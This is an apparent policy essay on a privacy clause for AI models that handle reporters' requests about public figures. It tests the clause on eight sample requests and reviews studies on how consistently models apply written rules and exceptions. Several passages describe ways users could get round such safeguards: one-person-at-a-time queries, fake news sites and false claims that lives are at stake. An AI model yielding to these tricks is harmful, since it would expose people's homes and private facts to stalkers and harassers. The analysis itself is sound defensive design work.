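The clause below is only an illustration. No developer uses it, and a working version would need many more definitions and examples.

> A *public role* means holding or seeking public office, exercising official power, or running an organisation that receives public money. A *protected detail* means the exact address of a residential property, a person's current location or daily routine, private contact details, health information, any private fact about a child, or a name worked out from a face.
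>
> 1. You may translate, summarise and analyse material the user supplies, but do not turn it into a directory of protected details. Paragraphs 2 to 4 apply to everything you add from elsewhere.
> 2. Do not find or disclose protected details, whatever the user's job, purpose or claim of consent.
> 3. Do not compile lists of named people and private facts about them, except for people who hold the same public office. You may give totals without names.
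> 4. You may find and disclose any other private fact about a person with a public role if it bears directly on how they perform that role or whether they qualify for it. Cite an official record or a reliable publication.
> 5. When you withhold a fact, offer a safer way to answer the user's question if there is one.
> 6. Nothing in this clause suspends logging, monitoring for abuse or anyone's right to complain about an answer.

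### Eight requests

In this comparison, the rule without an exemption is OpenAI's October 2025 text, which already allowed a model to summarise material the user supplied.

| Request | Under the clause | With no exemption | If the user is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise leaked council minutes that the user uploaded | Summarises them | Summarises them | A thief gets a summary of something he already has |
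| List a mayor's property holdings | Lists land and commercial property with sources, and gives only the district of any house | Unclear, and a cautious model refuses | An angry tenant learns what the mayor owns but not where he lives |
| Find a minister's home address | Refuses, but may say whether she lives in her constituency | Refuses | A stalker learns at most which constituency she lives in |
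| Identify a police officer from a photograph | Reads out a visible badge number but does not name him from his face | Probably refuses to name him | Someone seeking revenge gets a number that he could have read himself |
| List all convicted people in a town | Refuses to give names, but may give totals by offence | Refuses | The user gets statistics |
| Check a candidate's old conviction | Reports it with a source if it bears on the office | Depends on whether the model considers it private | A rival gets a true fact that voters may also want |
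| Find a crime victim's medical history | Refuses | Refuses | The user gets nothing |
| Find a company's press contact for a right of reply | Gives it | Gives it | The press office gets an unwanted call |

The clause clearly improves the result for an honest reporter in only two of the eight cases, the mayor's property and the candidate's conviction. Both concern people who hold or want power. Four requests fail under either rule, although the clause helps somewhat with three of them. The uploaded minutes and the press contact need no exemption.

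The mayor's property is a difficult case because a registry search may return his house along with his farmland, and the model often can't tell which of several houses he lives in. The clause therefore treats every residential property as a possible home. A reporter who suspects that he rents out unsafe flats would have to look up their addresses herself.

In the candidate's case, the claim that matters is about the candidate, and the model can check it against the election authority's list. If he is on it, a reporter and a rival get the same answer. An employer who falsely describes a job applicant as a candidate gets no information about the applicant's record. The model should give the date of the conviction, the sentence and the result of any appeal, and check whether the court still lists the conviction.

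The most uncomfortable refusal is the request to identify the police officer in a photograph. A reporter with a picture of an officer beating a protester has an excellent reason to want the officer's name. But a false match could send angry people to the wrong officer's home, and a correct one could help someone attack him. His badge number is often enough for a formal complaint. If a court report later names him in connection with the beating, the model can repeat the name, because he was exercising official power.

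The reporter can ask the victim for his medical history. If he gives her his hospital records, she can upload them and have the model look for signs of negligence. Similarly, if the leaked minutes mention that a council employee has depression, the model can translate that passage, but it can't look for more information about the employee's health.

### Where the clause fails

Plenty of important reporting concerns people with no public role. Suppose a reporter is investigating a private swimming coach whom former pupils accuse of abuse. The clause lets the model analyse the statements she has collected, but not search for earlier complaints against him. A developer could extend paragraph 4 to anyone accused of serious wrongdoing. That would help the reporter, but it would also help people investigate former partners by making such accusations against them.

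People can get round the ban on lists by asking about one person at a time, unless the developer monitors whole accounts. The ban also blocks some good projects. For example, the tenants' group that wants to name landlords with convictions for violence would get only the number of such landlords.

Someone could also abuse the source requirement by setting up a fake local news site that describes his target as a candidate. Official records are harder to fake, but they aren't always true. In a country that convicts opposition politicians on false charges, paragraph 4 would let the model repeat those convictions to voters. The model should at least add that the politician or outside observers dispute them.

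Some failures come from ignoring the user's intentions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that written rules alone are not enough for moderation, because meaning depends on context and intention. The clause avoids part of this problem by relying on information available to the model, so even an excellent reporter gets the same answer as someone who is merely curious.

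### Whether models would apply it consistently

Models disagree even about how OpenAI's existing rules apply. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models from different companies the whole Model Spec and asked whether particular answers complied with it. Any two models agreed about 70% of the time. Overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The test requests deliberately set two values against each other, so everyday requests would probably cause less disagreement. But a reporter's request for a private fact also creates such a conflict, between privacy and free expression.

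Better wording can reduce the disagreement. In a study by He and colleagues, five open models judged whether real chatbot answers followed 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations tested. The researchers then revised five rules and measured how far judgements varied across 12 methods of legal interpretation, such as reading a text narrowly or broadly. One revision changed a duty to "respect everyone's privacy", among other rights, into a ban on infringing it. The measure of disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096.

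Some of that gain may be less useful than it looks. Most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with privacy, and it is hard to say whether a recipe, for example, "respects" someone's privacy, but it doesn't infringe it. He and colleagues also acknowledge that models may interpret a rule consistently but not as its author intended. Even so, their result is a reason to write prohibitions where possible, as paragraphs 2 and 3 do.

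Adding detail to a definition does more to make its application consistent than polishing the wording. Berlin and Swanda (2026), at the technology company Cisco, replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with much longer ones that ruled on many borderline cases. Their definition of harassment runs to over 300 lines. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* reports that this reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57, largely because of explicit exclusions. Three models reading the definition of non-violent crime disagreed on 84 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 301 for three people reading the same text. A small model did far worse than the larger ones, which matters because many chatbots use small models to save money.

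By that standard the illustrative clause is much too short. "Bears directly on" would need dozens of rulings, for example on whether the phrase covers a candidate's shoplifting conviction at age 18 or a finance minister's bankruptcy. Berlin and Swanda found such gaps by looking for cases where models from different companies disagreed, then rewrote the definition. A developer could do the same with requests about public figures.

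Exceptions are harder for models to apply than prohibitions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed rules with specific exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought them closer to human judgements. But when one model called a post rude and another called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. In the case of the mayor's land, one model could similarly cite the ban on private facts while another cited paragraph 4.

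An exception can also make a model more lenient in general. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied slurs that some communities have reclaimed as friendly or proud terms. They added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier, saying that reclaimed use was not a violation. The model's average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. Its accuracy score rose because it had been flagging too many posts, but it got no better at telling the two uses apart. The model was an older one, and the test covered only 300 posts. If the result carries over, a public-interest exemption would help honest reporters but also lead a model to release some facts that the clause is supposed to protect.

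Evidence on how models apply professional rules is more encouraging. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on dilemmas from medicine, law, finance and national security, some of which turned on a recognised exception. The models' recommended actions matched professional standards 95.9% of the time overall. The models rarely missed a valid exception, and even more rarely applied one wrongly. The study did not cover journalism.

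In a second experiment, the models matched professional standards 93.7% of the time overall when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. But serious situations also seemed to make them more likely to disclose information. In medical confidentiality cases where the right answer was always to keep the secret, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the situation sounded more serious. Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30%. A user could exploit this by falsely claiming that lives depend on finding the minister's house tonight. Paragraph 2 therefore excludes the user's purpose altogether.

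Models also vary in how often they consider an exception. When users had a justified reason to depart from a rule, the models in *Blind Refusal* (2026) discussed that reason in 37% to 82% of their answers. Models can also apply an exception without enough evidence. *RuleWeaver* (2026) describes one that did so because of an email that only promised a future draft. A user's promise to publish a story is no better evidence.

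Most models would probably apply the ban on home addresses consistently, and the ban on lists almost as consistently. They would disagree much more about which facts bear directly on a public role and which publications are reliable. Worked examples should help with both. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal theory, recommends combining general principles with decided cases. Majumdar and colleagues found that past decisions alone guided models about as well as written rules did, though at roughly three times the cost for the leading commercial models.

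Before adopting such a clause, a developer should test it on pairs of similar requests, such as one about a mayor's farmland and one about his neighbour's. The model should answer the first and refuse the second, however the user words them. If the clause makes the model answer both more often, the developer has only weakened its privacy rule. The developer would also need to repeat the tests after every update, since Simpson and colleagues saw results change within weeks under the same model name.
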